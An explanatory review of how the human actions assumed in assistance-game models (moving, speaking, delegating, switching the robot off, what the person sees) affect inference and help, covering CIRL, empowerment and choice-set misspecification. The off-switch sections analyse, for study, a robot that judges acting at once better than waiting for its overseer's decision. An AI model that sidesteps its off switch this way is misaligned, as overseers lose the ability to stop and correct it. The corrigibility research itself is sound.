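# How the assumed human action space shapes what assistance algorithms recommend

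## What an assistance algorithm assumes a person can do

An assistance algorithm chooses how a machine should help a person, given only partial information about what the person wants. It uses a model of the person that includes a list of the things the person can do, called the human action space. A designer usually writes this list before anyone uses the machine, so it may omit things the real person does every day or include things the real person cannot do. Where the difference matters, "assumed human action space" means the list in the model rather than the person's actual abilities.

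When a robot tidies a kitchen with its owner in the room, the owner can move things, speak to the robot, tell it to take over a job such as the washing-up, or press its off switch. A designer might include all four actions in the robot's model of the owner, or only the movements. If the model includes only the movements, then in the model the owner cannot say "leave the big pan out".

### The parts a designer fills in

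Most of these models use the same five terms. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, including where each plate is and whether the stove is on. An action is something the owner or the robot can do in that state. Transitions give the probability of each next state. For example, a wet glass in the robot's gripper might reach the shelf 99 times in 100 and fall to the floor once. A reward is a number for how good a state or an action is, here always from the owner's point of view. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the actor knows.

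An assistance game puts two players into this setting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it by a set of states, a set of human actions, a separate set of robot actions, transitions, a starting distribution, a discount on later rewards, and a reward that depends on a hidden parameter. In the kitchen, the parameter might be whether the owner wants the pans on hooks or in a drawer. Only the owner knows it, but both players receive the same reward, so the robot gains by finding out and the owner gains by teaching. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tries to solve such games at larger scale, credits the idea to this work and to an earlier model by Alan Fern's group called "hidden-goal MDPs".

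The definition doesn't specify which actions belong in the human action set. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person and a robot make office supplies, and the robot has to learn whether the person prefers paperclips or staples. The person can only make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, so the only way to express a preference for staples is to make some.

A designer must also specify what the person sees. Hadfield-Menell's group let both players see the full state and each other's moves. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and gives each player a set of possible observations and a rule for which one arrives. A designer can then represent an owner who has turned away and does not see the robot put a cracked glass at the back of the cupboard. The same paper adds speech by pairing every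 ordinary human action with every possible message, and the messages reach the assistant without changing anything else in the world. For example, four physical actions and ten messages make forty human actions.

Lists of human actions tend to stay short partly because long ones require much more computation. One standard way to solve an assistance game exactly is to have a planner choose, at each step, a decision rule that assigns the person an action for each thing they might want. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of options the planner faces as the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of possible wishes, multiplied by the number of robot actions. With ten possible wishes, four human actions yield about a million decision rules, and a fifth action raises this to nearly ten million. Later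 methods reduce the computation exponentially, but Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still judge the general problem too slow to solve while a robot is running.

### What three families of methods use the list for

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. An act is informative only in comparison with what the person could have done instead, so the algorithm uses the action space to interpret behaviour. If the owner sets the kettle beside the stove, the robot learns something because the owner could have put it elsewhere. The choice set is the set of options the algorithm assumes the person was choosing from when it interprets one piece of behaviour. It may be much smaller than the action space, or it may contain whole sequences of actions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many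 kinds of feedback fit this scheme. For instance, when someone switches a robot off, the paper takes the choice set to be "off" and "do nothing", so the press is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

To turn such evidence into a belief, the algorithm also needs a rule for how people choose. The usual rule is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its value, so good options are likely and poor ones remain possible. The algorithm combines this rule with its earlier belief about the person's goal to get a posterior, its belief after seeing the act. Jeon and colleagues warn that an unstated choice set is risky because nobody observes it and the designer may get it wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive,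 brightly packaged bag of peanuts without noticing the cheaper one. A robot that includes both bags in the choice set concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

Assistance games also use the action space to interpret what the person does, but unlike a passive observer, the machine must predict how the person will reply to its own move. Suppose a robot does not know which drawer the colander belongs in. If the owner can say "no, the other one", trying a drawer does little harm and helps the robot learn the right place. If the model leaves out such replies, a wrong guess goes uncorrected, so asking first looks better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a language assistant that compares asking with acting by simulating the user's possible answers and corrections. When users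 could correct it afterwards, the assistant often estimated that a question would add nothing.

Methods based on empowerment do not use the person's goal. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry into future states of the world. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two agents locked in separate rooms. The agent with a key has more empowerment, even if it never leaves. A kitchen robot that uses this measure would clear the floor between the owner and the worktop without asking what the owner meant to cook. The action space determines which kinds of influence count. If it includes only movements, the owner's measured empowerment does not fall when the robot stops responding to their voice.

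Empowerment methods are appealing partly because they don't have to infer the person's goal, which leaves less to get wrong. *AvE* (2020), an early method of this kind tested with real users, reports that inferring goals works better when the set of candidate goals is small and correct, and that raising empowerment can help more when the set is large or mistaken. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same idea to writing and code by having the assistant fill in predictable text and leave the real decisions to the person. These methods still depend on a human action space. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) names one structural requirement, that the environment contain some notion of actions taken by the human. It measures effective empowerment, which is how much information the person's actions carry about future states, given how the person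 actually behaves.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's capability-based power by how likely they would be to attain each of many possible goals if they pursued it. The robot forms no belief about which goal is the real one. The measure again takes the person's action set as an input, along with a model of how the person would behave given each goal.

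### Four ways to leave an action out

The model may omit an action the owner can take, represent it as noise or as part of the environment's behaviour, or include it but assign it the wrong meaning. These failures affect the robot's behaviour in different ways and need different repairs.

Most simply, a model can leave an action out. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a turn-based setting in which neither the robot nor the person can take a "wait" action. It also deliberately leaves out language to study how much a robot can learn from actions alone. A similar model of a kitchen could not represent an owner who stands back to see what the robot does next. In an example where a person and a robot stack blocks, Lazarski and Fisac exclude moves that are "possible in principle", such as starting a new pile far away, because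 people are exponentially less likely to make them under any of the goals considered.

When a person does something outside the assumed set of actions, the robot can sometimes detect the error. Freedman and colleagues point out that such a choice is impossible under the robot's model, and they recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default. This safeguard works only if the robot's sensors register the act. A robot with no microphone does not detect speech, so it carries on as before. The safeguard also does not help when the assumed set includes an option the person does not have. The shopper's purchase was in the robot's choice set, so the robot detected no error.

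When a machine treats a person's action as a disturbance, it reacts to the action but learns nothing from it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the prevailing approach to people who push on robot arms. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. In the paper's example, a robot carries a mug of coffee too high above a table. The person presses the arm down, but it rises again when released, so the person has to keep pressing. The paper proposes treating the same push as evidence about what the person wants, so that the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the task.

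Treating a person's action as part of the environment's dynamics is a subtler restriction, because the machine may still predict the action well. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the person and the assistant separate action sets but fixes the person's policy in advance. For any given goal, the assistant's transitions then cover both its own move and the person's response. The assistant still learns from what the person does, since the fixed policy differs from goal to goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this removes the person's reason to teach, because someone whose behaviour is fixed cannot decide to act more clearly when a robot is watching. Many practical systems accept this limitation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also fix a model of the user, since doing so turns a two-player game into a planning problem for one agent.

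A more extreme version of the same step is to assume that what the person does is unrelated to what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the robot expects the plan to be worth 10 and being off to be worth 0, and models the person as allowing plans 70 per cent of the time whatever their merits. Waiting is then worth 7, and acting at once is worth 10. Under this model, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options, because the person's decision carries no information about whether the plan is good. The robot therefore has no reason to leave the decision to the person, even though its model includes the off switch and the chance that the person will press it.

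An assistance algorithm can also misread actions that its model includes. A person pushing on a robot arm with many joints rarely changes only one thing, so an owner who pushes the arm to lower a mug may also tilt it. A robot that treats every aspect of the push as deliberate learns that the owner likes tilted mugs. Losey's group call this unintended learning, and they reduce it by letting the robot update only the one feature that best matches the correction. Words can be misread in the same way. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot that does not move at all would satisfy the literal meaning of "Do not go into the water". The better reading depends on what else the speaker could have said, because someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have asked for that. Jeon and colleagues also point out that a person who turns off a robot they could have corrected or spoken to reveals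 something by passing over the milder options. A model misses this information if it assumes that the person can only turn the robot off or do nothing.

### Rationality and the machine's own actions

The human action space is separate from the model of how well the person chooses, though people often conflate them because both affect the probability the algorithm assigns to a given act. Suppose the owner has two options, one worth one unit more than the other. Under the Boltzmann rule, the owner takes the better option about 73 per cent of the time when the rationality parameter is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 2. If the parameter is 1 and there is a third option as good as the best, the probability of the original choice falls from 73 to 42 per cent, although the owner is no more careless.

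*The Off-Switch Game* gives an example that separates the actions a person can take from their judgement in choosing among them. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the child cannot judge when to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The toddler is able to press the switch and lacks only the judgement. The adult has that judgement but may have fewer actions available, so a designer who describes the adult to the machine as irrational has changed the wrong part of the model.

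Assuming that a person is more rational also does not make up for assuming that they have too few actions available. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building example, the person wants one of two shapes, and at the critical moment can put a block on top of the pile or beside it. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape and interprets each move as that of someone building alone, it completes the wrong shape whichever move the person makes, even if it assumes a more rational person. Lazarski and Fisac's solution keeps the two moves and has the robot interpret them as deliberate signals. A designer could also add an action, such as saying "not that one", which would tell the robot which shape the person wants if it understood correctly.

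The other neighbouring choice is the machine's own set of actions, which Freedman and colleagues explicitly distinguish from the robot's assumption about the person's options. In the office-supplies example, the person can make two items, while the robot can make ninety of one kind or fifty of each. The two sets are easiest to confuse in delegation, the person's act of handing a task or decision to the machine, which may include taking it back. A robot that can wash up has washing-up among its own actions, but whether its owner can assign it that job, or take the job back halfway through, depends on the actions the algorithm assumes the person has. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, in their tests on household tasks, assume that users hand every physical action to the assistant. The user can make requests, answer questions and, in some versions, correct the result, but has no action for declining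 to delegate.

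## Which human actions published methods include

Papers on assistance tend to represent the human action space with a symbol that can stand for anything a person might do, then list specific actions in an example or experiment. The list is usually short. The table below covers ten models from nine papers and gives both the formal and concrete versions where they differ.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) adds spoken instructions to an assistance game, in a system called CLIPS. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general model of assistive software, such as recommenders and adaptive menus, and uses it to define terms such as delegation.

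These specifications show what each method assumed about people, but not whether an assumption did any harm, which depends on what people do when they use the finished system. For example, the Minecraft game in *AssistanceZero* has no chat, but a player can correct the assistant by breaking a misplaced block. Only a trial with and without chat could show how much harm its absence does.

| Model | Physical actions | Speech | Delegation | Stopping the system | What the person sees |
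|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fern and colleagues, general model | Any set the designer supplies | No separate channel; a message can be a change of state | None | None | The world state and their own goal |
| Fern and colleagues, helper-action model (doorman game) | Opening doors, moving, picking up an object | None | The person always accepts help that suits the goal | None | Their position, the open door and their own goal |
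| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Any set; in the examples, three production choices or four moves | None in the examples | None; the robot takes over at a fixed time | None | The world state, the robot's actions and their own preferences |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | None | None during the game | Allowing the robot's proposed action | Switching off, if the robot waits | The robot's proposal and its value |
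| *AvE* | Moves to free neighbouring squares, or six thruster settings | None | None | None | No observation model for the person |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Any set | No separate channel | None | None | The same joint state as the robot |
| *AssistanceZero* | Waiting, moving, placing and breaking blocks | None | None | None | The world and a blueprint of the goal |
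| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Moves and object handling in a grid or a simulated home | Instructions that summarise planned actions | Asking the assistant to do a step | None | The world state, their own goal and costs |
| Gori and colleagues | Any set; left or right in the pointing example | No separate channel | An overlap between what the user and the assistant can do | None in the examples | Possibly a partial view; the full task in the pointing example |
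| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Any set in the definition; none in the household tests | Requests, answers, corrections and closing messages | The user hands over every external action | Ending the conversation, in one version | The world state, the conversation and their own intent |

### Movement, speech and stopping

Eight of the ten models let the person act directly on the world or on a screen in their examples or intended use. Only two represent speech separately, and only two let the person stop anything. The owner of the kitchen robot could do all three within a minute, but none of the worked examples or experiments combines them.

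Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has an especially wide gap between its definition and its examples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a person who explains how to make coffee and shows a robot where the spare supplies are, while the robot asks what a button does. Their definition allows all of these actions, but in their examples the person either makes office supplies, as described earlier, or steers a robot around a grid. The robot then works alone in a second phase, called deployment, and in the office example the model leaves out anything the person does in that phase. The two phases follow a common form of robot training, in which a person demonstrates a task and the robot later imitates it. The paper gives no reason for leaving speech and an off switch out of the examples.

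In the off-switch game, the person can only switch the robot off or let it proceed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present this as a simplification, made to keep the model "as simple as possible". They name several things they could have added, including more options for the robot, a second person, and a person who is unsure what the robot plans to do, but they do not mention more options for the person. They do allow that the person may have told the robot something about their preferences before the game starts.

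Players in *AssistanceZero* have many possible actions but only four kinds: waiting, moving, placing a block and breaking one. Placing and breaking each require a location, and placing also requires a type of block, so there are more than 20,000 possible actions, most of them unavailable at any given moment. Players cannot send messages, and the paper doesn't explain why. Another version of the game lets players gather blocks and hand them to each other, but the researchers used unlimited blocks so that the assistant could not help merely by fetching materials. Their proposal for future language assistants does treat chat messages as actions, and it lets the human end the conversation.

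The formal model in *AvE* has no human action set. It lists only the assistant's actions and treats whatever the person does as part of the transitions. *AvE* justifies this on the grounds that the assistant does not know the person's policy. The method still needs a list of human actions to compute empowerment, and it gets one by observing the person or from the controls that the person and assistant share. In a grid, the assistant assumes the person can step onto any free neighbouring square. In a moon-landing game, the player has six actions, because the main engine can be on or off while the side thrusters push left, right or not at all. The software copilot can override these inputs, and the player has no action for turning the copilot off.

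*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines a human action set alongside the robot's but deliberately leaves its contents open, because the method is meant to work without a theory of how people choose. A designer could include speech or an off switch, but the definition requires neither.

Gori and colleagues also leave the list to the designer, who specifies each side's actions in one step of their eight-step recipe for building a model. Their own examples include few human actions. In one, software adjusts how far a mouse pointer travels, and the user can only push left or right. They mention that some operating systems let people choose a constant pointer speed instead, but the user in their example cannot do this. In the other, a program teaches foreign vocabulary, and the learner's two "actions" are remembering a word and failing to remember it, so the learner cannot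 skip a word or end the lesson.

Someone has to decide when a conversation with a language assistant is over, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call termination control. In one version of their model, the conversation ends as soon as the assistant acts, which they describe as the usual assumption in earlier work on clarifying questions. In the other, the user can respond to the assistant's action with a correction or a closing message, but still cannot interrupt an action or decline to answer a question. The paper presents these rules as assumptions that make the simulated user reasonably realistic.

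### What counts as delegation

In the model of Gori and colleagues, the "task" is the passive part of an interface, such as a document or the position of a pointer. Delegation exists when the user and the assistant can both make at least one of the same changes to the task. For each such change, the delegation fraction is the number of times the assistant made it divided by the number of times either of them did. For example, if an email assistant files 30 messages in a week and the user files 10, the fraction for filing is 0.75. The paper uses the average of these fractions to measure how autonomous the system is.

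This definition covers who did the work but not who decided how to divide it. The fraction is 0.75 whether the user asked for help or the assistant started filing messages unprompted and ignored the user's objections. To represent the user handing over a job or taking it back, a designer has to add those acts to the user's list of actions.

Two more of the paper's definitions compare what the user and the assistant can do:

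- Augmentation means that the assistant can bring the task into at least one state that no user action can reach. Word suggestions displayed over a keyboard are an example. The amount of augmentation is the share of task states that only the assistant can reach.
- Modulation means that the user's actions never change the task directly, because the assistant mediates all of them. A mouse works this way, since software converts hand movements into pointer movements.

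These labels depend on the assumed human action space. A designer who forgets that users can file their own email will label a filing assistant as augmentation instead of delegation, even though the software and the user are the same. Modulation also matters for stopping, because if every human action goes through the assistant, a request to stop does too.

The remaining two definitions concern the assistant's policy. A system is adaptive if its policy changes as a result of past interactions, and reactive if its policy stays fixed. A neural network that keeps updating its weights during use is adaptive, while one that finished training before release is reactive, even if it takes the user's earlier actions as input.

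Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer to treating delegation as a human action. In CLIPS, the person plans for both players and can divide the work by saying, for example, "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" The assistant infers the person's goal from the request and may do more than the person asked, such as providing two red keys when the person asks for one but needs both.

In their household tests, which involve physical actions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that "users delegate all such actions to the agent". They leave settings where both the user and the agent can act to future work. Their formal definition does let the user act outside the conversation, so the restriction comes from the user model and the tests.

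In the helper-action model of Fern and colleagues, each assistant action prepares for one of the person's own actions, for example by opening the door they are about to use. If the person considers the prepared action good for their goal, they always take it. They can still ignore help that does not suit their goal. Fern and colleagues restrict the person's response in this way because people in the general model are free to ignore useful help, which makes it harder to guarantee that a simple assistant will do well.

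### What the person sees

Most of these models assume the person can see the whole situation. Fern and colleagues make the world fully observable "for simplicity" and expect their methods to extend fairly easily to partial views. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assumption also reduces the computation. If the person's preferences are the only private information, a single planner needs to track only the combinations of world states and possible preferences, which number 1,000 for 100 states and ten possible preferences. If the person and the assistant could see different things, the planner might also have to track what each had seen so far.

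Other methods assume a full view without discussing it much. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses one joint state, with no separate observations for the person and the robot. In the *AssistanceZero* experiments, people could see the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. This matched the formal assumption that the person knows the goal exactly, which may not hold for someone still deciding what to build.

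Gori and colleagues give the user a separate observation step. In each round, the user sees part of the situation, updates their internal state and acts, and then the assistant does the same. They mention poor eyesight and fading memory as reasons a user's view may be incomplete. In their pointing example, however, the user sees the pointer and every target perfectly, and only the assistant's beliefs are hidden. Incomplete human observation is the main subject of the model by Emmons and colleagues described earlier.

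### Why designers keep the list short

The most common reason for limiting the human's actions is the amount of computation planning requires. Gori and colleagues describe their fully general model as computationally intractable and explain that practical frameworks restrict it, often by fixing the user's policy. Fern and colleagues prove that even their more limited problem is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the person and the assistant take turns, so if each has five actions, a planner considers five options at a time instead of the 25 pairs that simultaneous moves would create. *AvE* estimates empowerment by sampling possible futures, which takes more computation as the action space grows. The paper defends small action spaces by pointing to useful applications that have them, such as steering a mobility device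 or steadying a utensil.

Longer lists of human actions also require more data about people. The best-performing human models in *AssistanceZero* used data from 18 recorded building sessions with five people. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. A model of players who chat would have needed recordings of players chatting. Fern and colleagues also had little data about each new user, so they initially assumed that people act almost optimally. They tested two of their games with 12 students but used simulated users for the slower planning methods, citing the cost and effort of human studies.

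*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures effective empowerment, partly because the assistant has only samples of what people currently do. If nobody presses the off switch in those samples, the switch adds nothing to the empowerment score.

To include speech, a designer needs a rule that connects words to goals. When a person moves a plate, the transition function gives the result, and the assistant can work out which goals the move serves, but a sentence may leave every object where it was. In CLIPS, the modelled speaker looks ahead along the shared plan, picks out the important actions, chooses a few at random and has a language model turn them into a sentence. The assistant then infers which plans could have produced the sentence. This works for "Hand me the blue key", but "That was the wrong key" does not summarise any planned action, so CLIPS has no command that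 corresponds to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not capture every reason a speaker might choose one sentence over another.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid such a narrow rule by having a language model propose several goals the user might have and score how well each fits the conversation. They chose these scores over the probability that the model assigns to the user's exact words because, they note, such probabilities often respond to irrelevant features, including typos and text length. Their approach can handle a much wider range of messages, but the meaning of each message now depends on which goals the model proposes and how it scores them.

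Researchers sometimes limit what the human can say because more speech would make a test too easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow only one instruction per problem in their game of keys and gems, because more information "would render goal inference trivial". The limit makes sense for testing how well an assistant handles an ambiguous sentence, but outside the test, a person who wanted a gem could say which one.

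## Formal results on inferring goals from a wrong list of options

Jeon and colleagues express the comparison between what a person did and what they could have done in a formula called reward-rational choice:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

C is the choice set, c is the option the person chose, and r is one guess about what the person wants. β is the rationality parameter, which is zero for someone who chooses at random. A sentence or a press of the off switch has no reward of its own, so r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for. For the off switch, that behaviour is stopping and staying put. The algorithm multiplies P(c | r, C) by the prior probability of r, then rescales the results to get the posterior.

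The options the person passed over appear only in the denominator, but they can change what the robot infers from the choice. Suppose the owner hangs a pan on a hook, and the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner insists on hooks or doesn't mind where pans go. If the hook is the only option in C, the act has probability 1 under both guesses, and the robot learns nothing. If C also contains a drawer, an owner who insists on hooks values the drawer one unit less than the hook, and an owner who doesn't mind values the two equally. With β at 1, the first owner uses the hook 73 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, so the same act now raises the robot's belief that the owner insists on hooks from 50 to 59 per cent.

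An extra option has this effect only if the guesses disagree about how good it is relative to the others. Throwing the pan out of the window is a bad idea whatever the owner prefers, so adding it to C barely changes the posterior. For a perfectly rational person, the formula reduces to a list of inequalities, one for each alternative, requiring the chosen option to be at least as good as that alternative. Leaving out a real option removes a true inequality, while including an unavailable one may add a false inequality. Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for any mismatch between the person's real options and the assumed ones.

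Jeon and colleagues also extend the formula to people who can give several kinds of feedback. In their model, the person first picks a kind, such as correcting the robot or switching it off, and then picks an option of that kind. They simulated a person supervising a robot near lava. When every possible correction led through the lava, the person tended to switch the robot off, and a robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. When the person made a correction instead, the unused off switch was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. But when the person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate formed worse beliefs and made worse decisions. A robot should therefore not count an off switch as a rejected option if the person never considered it, even if it was within reach.

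### What silence means

Silence is informative only if the person could have spoken. In a made-up example, a robot announces a plan that has a 50 per cent chance of being bad. A person who is able to object stays silent 20 per cent of the time if the plan is bad, and always stays silent if it is fine. The probability of a bad plan and silence is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability of a fine plan and silence is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the person says nothing, the robot's belief that the plan is bad therefore falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.167.

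If the designer leaves speech out of the model, silence is the person's only modeled option. It has probability 1 whether the plan is good or bad, so the robot's belief that the plan is good stays at 0.5. The robot may then ask an unnecessary question or abandon a good plan.

The more dangerous error is to include speech in the list of options when the microphone is off. Because the robot registers silence whatever the person does, it should still put the chance that the plan is bad at 50 per cent, but it calculates 16.7 per cent. This is also a case of missing observations, since the robot would register silence even if the person were shouting. If a good plan gains one unit and a bad one loses three, the robot expects going ahead to gain about a third of a unit, but the true expected value is a loss of one. If the robot pauses three times and treats each pause as a separate chance to object,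 its estimate of the chance that the plan is bad falls below 1 per cent.

A designer who is unsure whether the microphone works can include that doubt in the model. With a 50 per cent chance that it works, the probability of registering silence after a bad plan is 0.6, the average of 0.2 if it works and 1 if it doesn't. The belief then falls only to 0.375.

### Counting the same option several times

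A choice set can contain only real options and still mislead the algorithm if it lists some of them more than once. If three nearly identical routes pass to the left of a table and one passes to the right, and all four are equally good, the Boltzmann rule gives each route a probability of one quarter. It therefore predicts that people will go left 75 per cent of the time. With only one route on each side, it would predict 50 per cent.

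Gerard Debreu pointed out this problem with the underlying choice rule in 1960. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue that it is especially serious for robots, because physical movements form a continuum. Almost any path through a room has countless variants that differ by a centimetre, and some regions contain more of these variants than others. Their correction divides each option's weight by the density of similar options around it. If the three left-hand routes are effectively the same, each gets a third of its former weight, and the prediction returns to 50 per cent. The method measures similarity by comparing features such as distance from an obstacle. A bandwidth setting, estimated from a sample of routes, determines how close two routes must be to count as similar.

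Bobu and colleagues tested the correction in an online study with the sides reversed. In a control group that saw one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent of people went left. In a second group of 37 people, who saw one good route on the left and three on the right, 41 per cent went left. That differed significantly from the 23 per cent predicted by the Boltzmann rule, but not from the 47.5 per cent predicted by the corrected rule. Because the second group was small, the study is better evidence against the Boltzmann rule than for the exact size of the correction.

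Duplicates also affect what a robot learns. Under the Boltzmann rule, a demonstration with many close alternatives looks improbable whatever the person wants, so the robot learns too little from it and too much from a demonstration with few close alternatives. In simulations, the robot inferred goals better with whichever rule the simulated people followed. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In two of three tasks, the correction made inferences from single demonstrations depend less on which alternative paths the algorithm happened to sample. When the algorithm pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule gave more consistent answers, though consistent answers may still be wrong.

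A designer can easily list duplicate options for speech, because people can phrase the same objection in many ways. In the silence example, the Boltzmann rule with β at 1 gives a 20 per cent chance of silence about a bad plan if objecting is about 1.4 units better than staying silent. If the designer lists ten equally good ways to object, that chance falls to 2.4 per cent. If people still always stay silent about a fine plan, silence then lowers the belief that the plan is bad to 2.4 per cent instead of 16.7 per cent, even though the extra phrasings don't let the person express anything new. Dividing the weight of each phrasing by ten restores the original result.

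*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. The paper calls an algorithm robust if adding near-copies of existing responses does not significantly change the learned reward, and proves that one algorithm is not robust.

### A ceiling on what task moves can show

Lazarski and Fisac avoid duplicates in their block-building example by counting equivalent placements as one action. Placing a block north of the pile is the same action as placing it east, because the person doesn't care which way the shape faces. That leaves two actions, placing a block beside the pile or on top of it. Even without duplicates in the list, a robot can be unable to learn what the person wants.

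The pile has two blocks, and the person and the robot will each add one. The person wants a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side. The robot thinks the goal could be either the low shape or an L, which needs one new block at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns probability b to the low shape.

Suppose the robot interprets the person's move as that of a perfectly rational builder working alone. A builder who wants the low shape always places a block at the side. A builder who wants the L can start with either move, so places a block at the side half the time. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape becomes

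b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest belief the robot can reach after one move, however rational it assumes the person to be. A starting belief of 20 per cent rises to at most 33 per cent. If b is below one third, the updated belief stays below one half, which is why the robot completes the wrong shape whichever move the person makes, adding a top block after a side block and a side block after a top one.

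Lazarski and Fisac prove that such a ceiling exists whenever the person's move is among the best under more than one goal. The ceiling depends on how many best moves the model counts for each goal, so duplicates matter here too. If a designer counted the four sides of the pile as separate moves, the low shape would have four best moves and the L five. By the same calculation, the starting belief below which the person cannot get the low shape would rise from one third to four ninths.

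### Reading the same moves as signals

Lazarski and Fisac's robot reads moves as signals by modeling a person who anticipates how a naive robot, which treats every move as a task step, will respond. It interprets the real person's move as if the modeled person had made it, which removes the ceiling.

Each correctly placed block earns one point and each wrong one loses a point. If the starting belief in the low shape is 20 per cent and a naive robot chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the robot places its block at the side 34 per cent of the time after the person places one there. After the person places a block on top, it adds another on top 12 per cent of the time. A person who wants the low shape can therefore expect 0.68 points from a side block and −0.24 from a top block. Someone who wants the L can expect 1.32 from a side block and 1.76 from a top block, because a top block removes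 the naive robot's uncertainty about the goal. The best move now depends on which shape the person wants. As the person's assumed rationality rises, the robot's belief in the low shape after a side block approaches certainty.

This requires the imagined naive robot to sometimes act against its own best guess. If it never did, at this starting belief it would complete the L after either move, and a person who wanted the L would have no reason to prefer the top. If the naive robot is nearly perfect, the signal is weak, and the real robot must assume the person is extremely rational to detect it. For starting beliefs below one third, the rationality parameter the real robot must assume for the person grows exponentially with the naive robot's rationality parameter.

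Each goal also needs at least one best move that no other goal shares. Two moves can therefore identify at most two goals in one step. To distinguish a third shape, the person would need another turn or another action, such as a word.

Finally, the signal must be free, meaning that the move that identifies a goal is also a good first step towards it. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when every goal has its own free signal, this one round of reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game. The computation time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

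The simulation calculated the robot's belief after a side block for a range of starting beliefs (b) and rationality parameters. Belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b) when the robot read moves as task steps. When it read them as signals, belief approached certainty, even from a starting belief of 1 per cent, provided the robot assumed enough rationality. Nobody built anything with the robot, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that people send these signals.

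### When people are not trying to communicate

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is safer for a robot to assume people are not trying to teach it about their goal. In their terms, a literal person simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that teach the robot about it. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where person and robot share a payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

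The proof compares each pair with a third pair, in which both the robot and the person are literal. Replacing the literal person with one who teaches can't make the result worse, because the proof defines teaching as behaviour that does at least as well with a literal robot as literal behaviour does. Replacing the literal robot with one that expects lessons can't improve the result, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

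In the block example, suppose 20 per cent of people want the low shape, the robot knows this, and everyone chooses perfectly. The table gives the share of people who get the shape they want.

| How the robot reads moves | Person builds as if alone | Person signals deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| As task steps | 80% | 80% |
| As signals | 60% | 100% |

A robot that interprets moves as task steps always builds the L, which satisfies the 80 per cent of people who want it. A robot that interprets moves as signals satisfies everyone who signals. But among people who want the L and build as if alone, half start with a side block, which leads this second robot to finish the low shape instead. With these numbers, interpreting moves as signals satisfies more people overall only if more than half of all people signal.

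Milli and Dragan also tested the two assumptions on data from 60 people, collected by Mark Ho's group. Participants moved through grids in which each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them points. The experimenters told one group that another person would learn from their path and that they would receive a bonus based on the learner's points. Even with this group, the literal robot inferred which colours were safe slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, but the difference was not significant.

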